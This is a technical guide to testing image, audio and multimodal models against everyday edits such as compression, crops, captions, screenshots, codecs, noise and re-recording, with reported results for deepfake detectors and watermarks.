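Speed matters less in testing than in training. At these rates, AugLy would take about 68 minutes to re-encode 100,000 images, and Albumentations just over three. A tester does this once and keeps the files, but a training program may repeat it on every pass through the data, and using AugLy would then add about an hour to each pass.

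### Which libraries people still maintain

AugLy has changed little since that comparison. Bitton and Papakipos' page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, still listed version 1.0.0 as the current release in mid-November 2026. That version came out on 29 March, almost certainly in 2022, judging by the software versions in its upload record. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, recorded a more recent change to the code, on 28 February 2025, along with 26 open issues. Its record dates from April 2025, so there may have been later changes. Installing AugLy from PyPI leaves out the work done since 1.0.0. Installing from the repository includes it, but the tester then has to record the exact revision, because the version number won't identify the code.

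Outdated instructions and dependencies also cause installation problems. AugLy's official *Get Started* page still gives the commands for version 0.2.1 and earlier, while the PyPI page gives `pip install augly[all]` for version 1.0.0. The video guide describes finding FFmpeg through `distutils`, a module that Python removed in version 3.12, so video tests may need an older Python or a package that supplies the missing module. AugLy has the permissive MIT licence, but some of its dependencies have other terms.

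Iglovikov (2025), who maintains Albumentations, announced a successor to the library in *AlbumentationsX*. The last version of the old package, 2.0.8, came out on 27 May 2025 under the MIT licence, and its repository was archived in July. The old package still works and is free to use, but it will get no more bug fixes or compatibility updates, according to the notice in Ecosyste.ms' *Albumentations*.

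The successor, AlbumentationsX, is available under either a paid commercial licence or version 3 of the AGPL. The AGPL option is free, but a company that distributes software containing the library, or offers a modified version to users over a network, has to make source code available on the same terms. Albumentations says that commercial or internal use doesn't by itself require a purchase, so a company that only runs tests in-house may not need the paid licence. It should check the terms before putting the same code into a product. In Albumentations' *Release 2.0.9*, the maintainer says he could not earn enough under the MIT licence to work on the library full-time.

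Albumentations is being developed rapidly. Its *Release 2.3.3* (2026) came out on 15 July, and by August it had reached version 2.6.5, at least 28 versions later. An actively developed library may have gained overlays since 2022, so it makes sense to check what it currently offers before writing any. imgaug looks much less active. An Ecosyste.ms entry from May 2025 recorded its last change on 30 July 2024.

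The lack of new releases is only a limited drawback for testing, because AugLy 1.0.0 will make the same crop next year as long as it still runs. A tester who installs the newest AlbumentationsX each month may be running different code each time. Age matters more for the content of the edits, since a mock screenshot from 2021 shows an interface that users may no longer see.

### When a short script is enough

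A script is enough when the change consists of resizing, cropping or re-encoding. To imitate X, for example, a script applies the resizing and compression rule from the sample specification. A general-purpose library won't contain that rule, so the tester has to write it in any case. For video, one FFmpeg command can do the whole job:

`ffmpeg -i in.mp4 -vf scale=-2:720 -c:v libx264 -crf 28 -c:a aac -b:a 128k out.mp4`

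This scales the picture to a height of 720 pixels, compresses it as H.264 with a constant rate factor of 28, and compresses the sound as AAC at 128 kilobits per second. It encodes the video only once. Separate library calls for scaling and compression might encode it twice, which would degrade it more than the platform does.

Short scripts can introduce errors of their own. Phones often store an upright photograph sideways, with metadata that viewing software uses to rotate it. A script that resizes the pixels and drops the metadata produces a sideways picture, so the tester measures the effect of rotation when they meant to measure recompression. The tester would notice this by looking at twenty outputs.

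A library saves more work when the edit involves design, such as placing a picture in a mock app interface, wrapping a caption or drawing emoji. It also helps with keeping records and moving bounding boxes. Testers can easily combine the two approaches, because AugLy's `apply_lambda` function accepts their own code. For example, a chain of edits can begin with an AugLy caption and then apply the X rule.

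### Making the test repeatable

Repeating a test means giving a second model, or the same model a year later, exactly the same altered files. Random choices in the editing code can change those files from one run to the next unless the tester sets a seed, a starting number that makes a random generator produce the same sequence every time. Python and NumPy have separate generators, so the tester has to seed each one the code uses.

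If the tester sets only one seed at the start of a run, removing the tenth image may change the crop of every later image. A safer method is to compute a new seed for each copy from its file identifier and the name of the change. Better still, the tester can draw all the settings once, save them in a table, and have the program read them.

The same setting can produce different pixels in different software versions, so the tester should record the versions of FFmpeg, the H.264 encoder, the image library and Python. AugLy uses whichever copy of FFmpeg it finds on the computer, unless the tester names one through the variables `AUGLY_FFMPEG_PATH` and `AUGLY_FFPROBE_PATH`. A container, which packages a program with the software it needs, can keep all these versions fixed.

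A bug fix in a library can change test results. According to AugLy's *Releases*, version 1.0.0 made all text augmentations preserve the original spaces. A typing-error test on an earlier version could therefore also have changed the spacing, so a model sensitive to spaces might score differently on the two versions even with the same settings.

A tester who writes their own overlay code should store the font and emoji files with it. If a script specifies a font that the computer doesn't have, the system may substitute one with wider letters, and the caption then covers more of the picture. AugLy avoids much of this by including Noto fonts, Twitter's Twemoji images and screenshot templates. The licence for the Twemoji images requires attribution, which matters if the tester publishes the altered pictures.

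The most reliable safeguard is to keep the altered files, because a different processor or number of threads can slightly change a video encoder's output even when every software version is fixed. Storage is rarely a problem for images. Making 12 changes to each of 5,000 pictures produces 60,000 files, which take up about 9 gigabytes at 150 kilobytes each. The tester should also store a checksum for each file, a short code used to detect whether the file has changed. If privacy or copyright prevents sharing the files, the tester can publish the code, settings and checksums. Anyone with lawful access to the originals can then rebuild the set and check which files match.

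## Images: compression, crops, captions and screenshots

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each usually stored as three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. Compression changes nearly all of these numbers slightly, a caption replaces some of them completely, and mirroring only moves them. A classifier that recognises a flooded street may still work after all of these edits, while a detector of AI-generated content can fail because an edit too subtle to see has removed the evidence it relies on.

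### What the JPEG quality setting removes

A JPEG encoder describes each block of 8 × 8 pixels by 64 weights, which it rounds in steps. For brightness, it first subtracts 128 from each of the block's values *f*(*x*, *y*), then computes each weight as:

*F*(*u*, *v*) = ¼ *C*(*u*) *C*(*v*) Σ *f*(*x*, *y*) cos[(2*x* + 1)*u*π/16] cos[(2*y* + 1)*v*π/16]

The sum covers all 64 pixels. The numbers *u* and *v* run from 0 to 7 and set how quickly the pattern alternates across and down, so *u* = *v* = 0 gives a flat tone and *u* = *v* = 7 gives a fine checkerboard. The factor *C* is 1/√2 when its index is 0 and 1 otherwise. If a weight is smaller than half its step, rounding sets it to zero and that pattern disappears from the block.

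The widely used libjpeg software has a standard table of steps, which it multiplies by (200 − 2*q*)/100 for a quality *q* of 50 or more, and by 50/*q* below that. For brightness, this gives:

| JPEG quality | Step for the flat tone | Step for the finest pattern | Strongest fine checkerboard that vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 2 | 10 | ±1 brightness level |
| 90 | 3 | 20 | ±2 |
| 75 | 8 | 50 | ±6 |
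| 50 | 16 | 99 | ±12 |
| 30 | 27 | 164 | ±20 |

The last column follows from the formula, because a weight *F* makes the finest pattern swing by at most about 0.24*F* levels. If a generator leaves a checkerboard of two levels in a picture, compression at quality 90 can remove it. The water in the flooded street consists of much coarser and stronger patterns, so compression should affect a content classifier little until the quality is very low.

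Strong compression also adds faint edges at the borders between blocks in smooth areas such as sky. The flat-tone weight is eight times the block's average, so at quality 30 the averages of neighbouring blocks can differ only in steps of about 3.4 levels. *FAIR* attributes the poor result of its add-on at quality 50 to such edges. The add-on trains PatchCraft to depend more on the large-scale structure of a picture, and block borders can be mistaken for structure. This explanation is plausible, but *FAIR* does not test it separately.

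### Current detectors under compression

*Learning Continuous Source Responses for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (September 2026) compares a new detector, CuRe, with four others on AIGIBench, a test set with images from 20 sources. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on real images and on generated ones, so guessing gives 50%. CuRe's developers applied one change at a time to the images, without retraining any detector or adjusting its threshold.

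| Change | UnivFD | DRCT | DDA | GAPL | CuRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 73.4 | 85.0 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| JPEG quality 90 | 72.2 | 72.0 | 82.0 | 89.1 | 93.1 |
| JPEG quality 70 | 73.2 | 71.1 | 77.2 | 85.8 | 92.7 |
| JPEG quality 30 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 70.5 | 74.7 | 90.4 |
| Half the width and height | 71.2 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 92.7 | 92.2 |
| 1.5 times the width and height | 71.5 | 68.3 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 92.9 |
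| Blur, σ = 2 | 74.5 | 63.9 | 70.0 | 84.5 | 90.4 |

GAPL and CuRe are 1.5 points apart on unaltered images and almost 16 points apart at quality 30, so the range of quality settings tested matters a lot. *RA-Det* tested only qualities 95, 90 and 85, although Facebook's estimated quality goes down to 61. GAPL lost only about two points at quality 90, so a test that stopped near there would miss most of its decline.

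CuRe's result comes from its own developers, who did not establish why the model is robust. They blend a real image with a generated one, pixel by pixel, and train the model to estimate the proportions. They also re-encoded the generated training images as JPEGs at quality 96, to match the real ones. Either the blending or the re-encoding could explain the steady scores. On unaltered images, blending worked better than ordinary training to classify images as real or generated, but the developers did not repeat that comparison under compression.

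### Resizing and blur

Shrinking a picture combines several old pixels into each new one. If the pixel values in a row alternate between 100 and 110, averaging them in pairs gives 105 throughout, and the pattern disappears even if the file is then saved without loss. Enlarging adds new pixels between the old ones, which makes neighbouring pixels more alike. Many image generators contain a similar enlarging step, and some detectors rely on its traces. Such a detector might classify an enlarged photograph as generated, so a test needs both real and generated images that have been enlarged.

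GAPL and DDA react to resizing in opposite ways. GAPL leads by 17 points at half size but trails by about one point at 1.5 times the size. The three platform rules in the sample specification only shrink pictures, so testing with those rules alone would make GAPL look much better than DDA.

Many content classifiers shrink every picture to about 224 × 224 pixels before processing it, so first reducing a 4,000-pixel photograph to 720 pixels makes little difference to their results. The same reduction can greatly affect a detector that examines small patches at full resolution.

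Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, where a pixel at distance *d* gets a weight proportional to exp(−*d*²/2σ²). Because σ is measured in pixels, its effect depends on the size of the picture. If a photograph 4,000 pixels wide is blurred with σ = 2 and a classifier then reduces it to 224 pixels, σ shrinks to about a tenth of a pixel and the blur has practically no effect. Blur with σ = 2 applied after the reduction is severe. Setting σ as a share of the picture's width is safer.

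Testing an edit at only one strength can also be misleading about whether it raises or lowers accuracy. DRCT's balanced accuracy rose from 73.4% to 78.0% with σ = 0.5, but fell to 63.9% with σ = 2.

### When the file format gives the answer away

When a collection stores its generated images as PNGs and its real ones as JPEGs, as GenImage does, a detector trained on it can learn to recognise JPEG traces instead of generated images. If the test set has the same imbalance, the shortcut works there too, so the test will not expose it. Converting the real images to PNG does not solve the problem, because the effects of JPEG's rounding remain in the pixels.

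*Fake or JPEG?* (2024) shows how to tell whether a detector has learned this. Detectors missed many more of the generated images in the GenImage collection after those images were compressed. Compression may have erased the generator's traces, or it may have added something that the detectors associate with real photographs. The researchers also compressed natural images, which had no generator traces to erase and had never been compressed before. The stronger the compression, the more often the detectors correctly called these images natural, so they must have been treating compression itself as a sign of a real photograph.

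*RA-Det* gives a similar explanation for the high scores of DIRE, whose training set combined generated images in PNG format, often of fixed sizes, with JPEG photographs of many sizes. DIRE's scores drop substantially without these differences. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' test, where DIRE's score stayed steady on shared images even though recompression should have made the generated ones look real. At least for the version they tested, file format can't fully explain DIRE's scores.

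On *TextRich*, which has a similar imbalance, the best detector, NPR, found 81% of the generated images in the original files. After compression to JPEG quality 65, it found almost none in any of the six categories. A strong blur (σ = 3) hardly changed its accuracy, which is odd for a detector that supposedly relies on fine relations between neighbouring pixels. NPR may have learned in training to associate JPEG traces with real photographs. *TextRich* has no test with matched formats, so its results cannot show whether this caused the drop or whether compression removed the evidence NPR uses.

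A simple remedy is to re-encode every image at the same high quality before applying any edits, as *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* did at quality 95. Compression at quality 50 had appeared to raise one detector's ROC AUC by 0.022, but matching the formats halved the gain to 0.011. An average over generators would have hidden the fact that almost all of the remaining gain came from BigGAN, an older generator of small images, on which the detector's ROC AUC rose from 0.879 to 0.979. The researchers attribute this to the way BigGAN's enlarged, low-resolution images interact with compression.

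Re-encoding reduces the format difference but doesn't eliminate it, because the real photographs have now gone through JPEG compression twice. Starting from photographs that have never been compressed is better, if the tester can get enough of them. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports results separately for compressed and uncompressed real images, so readers can check whether a detector's score depends on compression.

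### Crops, mirroring and rotation

A crop deletes pixels at the edges and leaves the rest unchanged. It makes a classifier less accurate when the evidence was near the edge, and a copy detector less accurate when the remaining part has a different overall layout from the original. The specification needs to include how much of the area is left and where the crop was made, because cropping the top of the street photograph may remove only sky, whereas cropping the bottom removes the water.

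Mirroring an image loses no information, but it can stop a perceptual hash from matching the original. Suppose each of the hash's 64 bits records whether the weight of one coarse pattern is positive or negative. Half of the patterns are symmetrical from left to right and keep their weights when the picture is mirrored, while the weights of the other half change sign. So 32 of the 64 bits flip, about as many as would differ between two unrelated pictures. A system can still find the match by also searching with the hash of the mirrored query. Mirroring isn't label-preserving for every task, though, since it reverses written words and changes the answer to "Which hand is she waving?"

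Rotating an image by 90 degrees only moves its pixels, but rotating it by five degrees recalculates all of them, which slightly blurs the picture and leaves blank triangles in the corners unless the program crops them off. A model might react to the triangles rather than the tilt. Testers can check this by adding the same triangles to an upright copy.

### Colour filters

A brightness filter adds a constant to each pixel value, and a contrast filter multiplies each value's distance from a middle level. Any result above 255 becomes 255. Adding 60, for example, turns everything from 195 upwards white, so clouds lose their detail while darker areas keep theirs. Saturation filters move each colour towards or away from grey. The filters in phone apps often combine several of these changes with darker corners and artificial grain. The tester should vary each part separately before testing the combination.

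These filters mainly affect models that depend on colour, such as a classifier used to distinguish blood from muddy water. They can also affect copy detectors that first convert the image to greyscale. If a red car and the grass behind it had the same shade of grey, a filter that darkens reds and lightens greens makes the car stand out, which changes the image's hash. A plain brightness shift should do little harm to a detector that compares neighbouring pixels, because the differences between them stay the same wherever no pixel reaches maximum or minimum brightness.

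### Captions, emoji and screenshots

Pasting an overlay with opacity *a* gives each covered pixel the value (1 − *a*) × photograph + *a* × overlay. An opacity of 1 hides the covered part of the photograph completely, while 0.5 leaves it visible at half its contrast. Size and position matter as much as opacity, so a tester should put the same caption over the water, the sky and the middle of the photograph, and compare the results.

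Papakipos and Bitton argue that a model that detects violent or harmful images has to tolerate such edits, since otherwise a user could get past it by adding an emoji. Their example of a meme caption adds a black bar 75 pixels high, which is a quarter of the original height of a 300-pixel-high picture but only 2.5% of the height of a 3,000-pixel one. As with the σ of a blur, parameters in pixels therefore need to be chosen with the image's size in mind.

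A detector of AI-generated content may handle an added caption better than mild compression, because the caption changes only the pixels it covers if the tester saves the image losslessly.

A screenshot shrinks the picture and surrounds it with whatever else was on the screen. Suppose a phone with a 1,080 × 2,400 pixel screen shows a 4,000 × 3,000 photograph across its full width. The photograph shrinks to 1,080 × 810 and fills about a third of the screen. If a classifier then shrinks the screenshot so that its longer side is 224 pixels, the photograph covers only 101 × 76 pixels. The original photograph, shrunk the same way, would have covered 224 × 168, so the screenshot gives the classifier about a fifth as many pixels of the photograph.

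The tester can paste the same small photograph at the same place on a plain grey canvas to learn whether its reduced size or the interface causes the failure. If the model also fails on the grey canvas, the photograph is too small. If it fails only on the mock screenshot, the buttons and comments are causing the failure. For a copy detector, the tester should also include pairs of different photographs in the same interface to check for false matches.

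A screenshot isn't evidence that the content is real, either. *TextRich* contains 1,000 interface screenshots that OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 generated from scratch, user interface included.

### Photographing a screen

When someone photographs a screen, a second camera captures the picture again and adds its own noise, blur and colour errors. If the camera is at an angle to the screen, the rectangular picture becomes an irregular four-sided shape. Stripes called moiré can also appear as the pixel grids of the screen and sensor go in and out of alignment across the image. With 1.05 sensor pixels for each screen pixel, the stripes are 21 sensor pixels apart. With 1.10, they are 11 apart, so a small movement of the phone can change the pattern a lot.

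When someone photographs an image on a screen, the new file is in a sense a genuine photograph, and its pixels have a photograph's noise. This makes a generated image especially hard to identify for a detector that looks for a generator's traces. In *AgentFoX*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran existing detectors on the images that Li and colleagues had recaptured from prints, projections and screens. The table gives the detectors' accuracy.

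| Detector | Original files | Recaptured copies |
|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| RINE | 77.3% | 58.4% |
| PatchShuffle | 85.8% | 47.5% |
| SPAI | 72.6% | 54.0% |

PatchShuffle was the best of the four on the original files and the worst on the recaptured ones. The figures cover printing and scanning as well as photographs of screens, so they don't measure the effect of a screen alone. Yu and colleagues also found that models that reason about a picture's content, such as impossible shadows or malformed objects, became relatively more reliable after recapture. This makes sense because errors such as an extra finger can still be visible in a bad photograph.

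A program can imitate recapture by moving the four corners of the picture, then adding stripes, blur, noise and a colour shift, but the tester would have to guess many of the parameters. To check whether the imitation produces scores similar to those from real photographs of a screen, the tester can photograph 100 pictures on a screen from a few distances and angles, which takes an afternoon.

### The AugLy experiment on ImageNet

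Papakipos and Bitton's test of VGG16, ResNet-152 and EfficientNet-L2 covered every family of edit except recapture, though it is now mostly of historical interest. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct category was among the model's five highest-ranked categories, and subtracted each model's score on the 250 unaltered ImageNet pictures from its score on the edited ones. A fall of 12 points would mean that the model classified 30 fewer pictures correctly by this measure.

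They repeated the test with 250 pictures from ImageNet V2, which other researchers had collected to check whether models were too closely fitted to the original set. EfficientNet's losses were similar on both sets for every edit, and it again held up against every edit except blur and random noise.

Papakipos and Bitton credit this to training augmentations that included rotation, shearing, contrast, sharpness and "cutout". Cutout covers part of a picture with a black rectangle, so it resembles adding an emoji or caption.

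The three models differ in too many other ways to confirm that explanation. EfficientNet-L2 has about 480 million parameters, against 138 million for VGG16 and 60 million for ResNet-152. It also takes larger input images, and its training method, called Noisy Student, added some 300 million unlabelled images. Any of these differences could have helped it handle captions. EfficientNet's weakness under blur, which its training had not included, doesn't confirm the explanation either, because the chosen blur may have removed more of what the models needed than the chosen crop did.

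A fair test would train the same model design on the same pictures with and without cutout, then compare the resulting models on captioned images. Only the augmentation would differ, so a consistent gap over several training runs would be good evidence of its effect.

### Multimodal language models

A multimodal language model answers questions about pictures in text. It can be tested by asking the same question about the original picture and an altered copy. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) estimated how much distortion each model could fail to detect, then used those estimates to compress the pictures in 14 sets of questions. Compression below the thresholds for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed none of their answers. Heavy compression changed an average of 16% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because each had its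 own compression level, and newer models have since replaced all three.

A changed answer is also not always a robustness failure. If 16% of answers change, 10% of all answers might go from right to wrong, 3% from wrong to right, and 3% from one wrong answer to another. The robustness failure rate would then be 10%, but accuracy would fall by only seven points because the newly correct answers offset some of the failures.

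Broader tests mostly follow ImageNet-C, a standard set of image corruptions covering noise, blur, weather and digital distortions. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adapts it to multimodal models and fixes the corruptions so that each model gets the same altered pictures. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises several related studies. One of them, MMRobust-Bench, applied 14 corruptions to seven benchmarks and found only a weak correlation between accuracy and robustness, so the best model on clean pictures may not be the best on altered ones. Another compared 84 versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and found that the design of the image encoder strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

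ImageNet-C has no captions, emoji or screenshots, and captions deserve special attention here because these models can read. A caption may hide part of the picture, and it may also supply a wrong answer. For the flooded street, a tester could ask "Is the street under water?" and use three captions of the same size in the same place:

- a date, which measures the effect of covering part of the picture;
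- "Main Street after the storm", which gives a hint;
- "Main Street, dry again", which contradicts the picture.

The correct answer is "yes" each time. If the model fails only with the last caption, it is relying on the caption instead of the water visible in the image. The wording of the question matters because "What does this post claim about the street?" has a different correct answer for each caption.

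### Image watermarks under ordinary edits

An invisible watermark stores a short message in pixel changes too small to see, and a decoder later reads it. Compression can damage the watermark for the same reason it can damage a generator's traces, so designers tend to use stronger or coarser patterns and repeat each bit across the picture. Because of this repetition, the message may survive a caption that covers a tenth of the picture. Crops, rotation and screenshots can be worse, because they move the remaining pixels away from where the decoder looks for them.

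Testers often report bit accuracy, the share of a watermark's bits that the decoder reads correctly, but a small fall in bit accuracy can hide a large fall in detection. Suppose a watermark has 48 bits and the system accepts a picture when at least 41 of them match. Each bit of an unmarked picture matches by chance half the time, so the system would accept about one unmarked picture in 3.2 million. If an edit flips each bit of a real watermark with a 10% probability, independently of the others, bit accuracy averages 90% and the system still detects about 90% of the watermarked pictures. If the probability is 20%, bit accuracy averages 80%, but the system detects only about 23% of them.

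A useful test therefore sets the acceptance threshold first, then reports the share of marked pictures that the system still detects after each edit. It also runs unmarked pictures through the same edits, because repeated patterns in a mock interface or moiré stripes could make false detections more common than calculated. A sensible first setting is JPEG quality 75, which Kazempourradi and colleagues treat as a common default, followed by the crop and screenshot settings from the sample specification.

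## Audio: codecs, background sound, speed and pitch

A digital recording is a list of samples, numbers that give the air pressure at regular moments, typically 44,100 times a second for music. Many audio models convert the samples into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. An augmentation can alter the frequencies, the timing or both. As with images, a model that relies on the obvious content, such as a speech recogniser, often still works after changes that make a detector of synthetic speech fail.

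### Codecs and resampling

At low bit rates, MP3 and AAC encoders usually drop the highest frequencies. Their rounding error also spreads across each block of sound they process, so a faint hiss can start just before a drum beat. Opus, which many calling apps use, can switch to a method designed for speech. Voices therefore sound much better in Opus than in MP3 at 16 kilobits per second, but Opus may not preserve more of what a detector needs.

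A neural codec uses one neural network to reduce each short stretch of sound to a few code numbers, and another to generate new sound from them. The words and the voice stay the same, but the tester has to decide beforehand whether a genuine recording still counts as "real" after passing through the codec, as with neural compression of images.

Resampling changes the number of samples per second. A file with *r* samples a second can only represent frequencies up to *r*/2, so converting speech to 8,000 samples a second, as in a traditional phone call, removes everything above 4,000 hertz. That includes much of the difference between "s" and "f". Most transcripts stay correct because context helps, but a listener may be unable to tell whether an isolated word was "sin" or "fin". Converting the file back to a higher rate doesn't restore the lost frequencies.

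### Background sound and reverberation

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the average power of the wanted sound, *P*ₛ, with that of the noise, *P*ₙ:

SNR in decibels (dB) = 10 log₁₀(*P*ₛ / *P*ₙ)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, the noise has a tenth of the speech's power. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the noise's amplitude must be √0.1, or about 0.316, times the speech's. If the speech has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.10, the noise needs one of about 0.0316. If the noise recording has one of 0.05, the tester multiplies each noise sample by 0.0316/0.05, or about 0.63, and adds it to the speech.

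Pauses can distort this calculation. If someone speaks for only half of a recording, averaging over the whole file halves the speech's measured power, so noise meant to be 10 dB below the voice ends up 13 dB below it. It is better to measure the power only where someone is speaking.

The kind of noise matters too. White noise is equally strong at all frequencies, while traffic noise is strongest at low ones. *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards* (2026) mixes speech with eight everyday sounds at 10 dB, including typing, an air conditioner and an airport announcement. The announcement contains words, so the test needs a rule on whether the transcript should include them. Background music raises a similar problem for a music-matching system, because the edited recording also contains the added song.

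Reverberation adds many delayed, weaker copies of each sound. A program can imitate it by combining the speech with a room's impulse response, a recording of the room's echo after a very short sound. The usual measure is RT60, the time the echo takes to fall by 60 dB. With an RT60 of 0.52 seconds, a syllable's echo is only about 23 dB weaker after 0.2 seconds, when the next syllable may have begun. On a spectrogram, the echo smears the bands of energy that distinguish vowels. The label normally stays the same unless the echo makes the words unintelligible.

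### Loudness, speed, pitch and cuts

Changing the volume multiplies every sample by the same number, which leaves the balance of frequencies unchanged. Doubling the amplitude adds about 6 dB. If the boost pushes a sample past the format's maximum, the software sets it to that maximum. This is called clipping, and it adds harsh new frequencies. A 6 dB boost may clip one recording badly and another not at all, so the share of clipped samples is a better measure of intensity than the size of the boost. AugLy's `Clip` function instead extracts a passage from the recording.

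Playing a recording 1.25 times as fast shortens it to 80% of its length and raises every frequency by 25%, or almost four semitones. Time stretching changes the length without changing the pitch, and pitch shifting does the reverse. All three edits leave the words unchanged, but they can change the correct answer for a model that estimates a speaker's mood or a song's key. A strong pitch shift can also disguise a speaker so well that "same person" is no longer a fair label.

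Cutting a recording can leave a click, which has energy at nearly all frequencies. The tester has to cut the reference transcript at the same points. A cut can also reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when "not" is removed from "I did not sign it", or leave only the genuine part of a partly generated recording.

### Playing a recording aloud and recording it again

When someone plays a file through a loudspeaker and records it on a phone, the loudspeaker weakens the low frequencies, the room adds noise and reverberation, and the phone adjusts the volume. The new file is a genuine recording of what may be a synthetic voice. A detector of synthetic speech should still label a synthetic voice as synthetic, but a model that checks whether a live person is speaking should change its answer.

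### Synthetic-speech detectors under processing

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to detect speech that imitates a real person. Its recordings come from almost 2,000 speakers using their own equipment. The organisers left some test recordings uncompressed and passed each of the others, both genuine and synthetic, through one of 11 codec conditions, including MP3 at 45–256 kilobits per second, Opus at 6–30, and the neural codec Encodec at 1.5–24.

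The contest scored each entry by adding 1.90 times the share of genuine recordings it rejected to the share of synthetic ones it accepted, so lower scores are better. Accepting everything gives a score of 1, and an error rate of 9% on both kinds gives about 0.26. A later paper with the same main title, *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), breaks the results down by codec. Encodec, alone or combined with MP3, was hardest, followed by codecs that keep only frequencies up to 4,000 hertz. Among the better half of entries that could use outside training data, the median score was 0.26 under Encodec and below 0.2 under the other codecs.

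These costs assume the best possible threshold for each entry, which nobody knows in advance. The winner's cost was only 0.075 by this measure, but it was 1 at the threshold of about −0.64 that the organisers had fixed beforehand. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, all above that threshold, so it accepted every recording. A simple rescaling of the scores largely solves this problem, but testers can't detect the problem from the ranking alone.

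*Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which entrants never saw the test files. The table shows results for the leading team, ISPL. The last column is calculated from the team's balanced accuracy and its accuracy on real recordings (92–95%).

| Change to the generated speech | Balanced accuracy | Generated clips detected |
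|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 79% |
| MP3, 16 kilobits per second | 83% | 73% |
| AAC, same rate | 77% | 61% |
| Opus, same rate | 69% | 45% |
| MP3, then AAC, then MP3 | 67% | 41% |
| Resampled to 16,000 samples a second | 77% | 61% |
| White noise, SNR 15–40 dB | 70% | 47% |
| Pitch shift | 85% | 77% |
| Time stretch | 85% | 77% |
| Encodec | 92% | 91% |
| Reverberation | 75% | 58% |
| Car noise | 67% | 42% |
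| Played aloud and re-recorded | 62% | 32% |
| Car noise, reverberation and re-recording | 58% | 24% |

Even at the strongest setting, the white noise had only about 3% of the speech's power, yet ISPL missed more than half of the noisy clips. Viper-Purdue, another leading team, detected almost none of them. The order of the codecs varied between teams, and the codec, noise, pitch and stretch rows are each based on 260 clips, so differences of two or three points mean little. The organisers chose the last four changes, from reverberation down, because these did most to defeat their own detectors, so they test evasion.

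Encodec was the hardest codec in ASVspoof 5, but in this contest it made generated speech easier to detect, probably because Trapeznikov and colleagues altered only the generated clips. They suggest that neural codecs leave traces like those of speech generators. If so, the traces help a detector when only fake speech has them, but cause false alarms when real speech has them too. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) supports this explanation. It tested detectors under seven neural codecs, and the most fragile were those trained with codec-generated speech as examples of fakes. A test therefore has to apply every codec to real recordings as well.

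Bit rate matters for neural codecs as it does for MP3. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that the errors of three detectors generally increased as the bit rate fell.

### Results on recordings posted online

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 56.5 hours of audio that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024, much of it from X, TikTok and other social media. They tested three public detectors. The table gives the ROC AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

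| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | Posted recordings | Posted recordings, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

These detectors' scores on the clean benchmark did not predict their performance on the new collection. The last column shows their scores on 40% of that collection after further training on the other 60%, so the designs themselves can handle much of this material. But both parts may contain the same voices and speech generators, and the improvement might be smaller on newer fakes.

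After this training, accuracy was still about 18 percentage points lower on clips with background music, and the share of fakes the detectors missed was 26 points higher. Ordinary background noise was associated with a drop of about 8 points. Music may not be the whole cause, since people who add it may also use different generators. A tester could check this by adding the same music to clips that the detector had classified correctly without it.

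The best commercial detector reached 89% accuracy, but the labelling method may have inflated that figure. When Chandra and colleagues could not trace a recording's source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of generation and at least two commercial detectors flagged it.

### Separating processing from new voices

A posted recording usually differs from a benchmark in its speakers, microphone, speech generator and processing, so a low score doesn't show which difference caused the failure. The tester can separate the effect of processing from that of the voices by testing old and new voices, each with and without processing. For example, the error rates might be 2% for old clean speech, 8% for old processed speech, 15% for new clean speech and 30% for new processed speech. Processing then adds 6 points for old voices and 15 for new ones, while the new voices add 13 points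 even without processing. To split those 13 points between speaker and generator, the tester can try new speakers with an old generator and old speakers with a new one.

Most speech tests report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine recordings a detector rejects equals the share of fake ones it accepts. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports this rate for one detector on ASVspoof 5. It ranged from 2.88% to 4.48% across codecs and from 0.48% to 7.74% across methods of making the fake speech, so the method mattered more than the codec for this detector. Codecs had a much stronger effect on an older entry. *ASASVIcomtech* (2024) reports a rate of 1.17% on uncompressed speech and severe losses in performance under MP3 combined with Encodec.

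For simpler detectors, processing can still be the main influence on error. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, trained a detector on 36 measurements of the voice, such as its pitch and resonances. Its equal error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when they tested it on compressed speech from a later contest. The data set also changed in that comparison, but within the later set alone, the rate varied by 13.1 points between codec conditions. A version with only four measurements varied by 3.4 points. It was more stable mainly because it started worse, at 17.0%, and it ended at 22.9%, close to the full version's rate.

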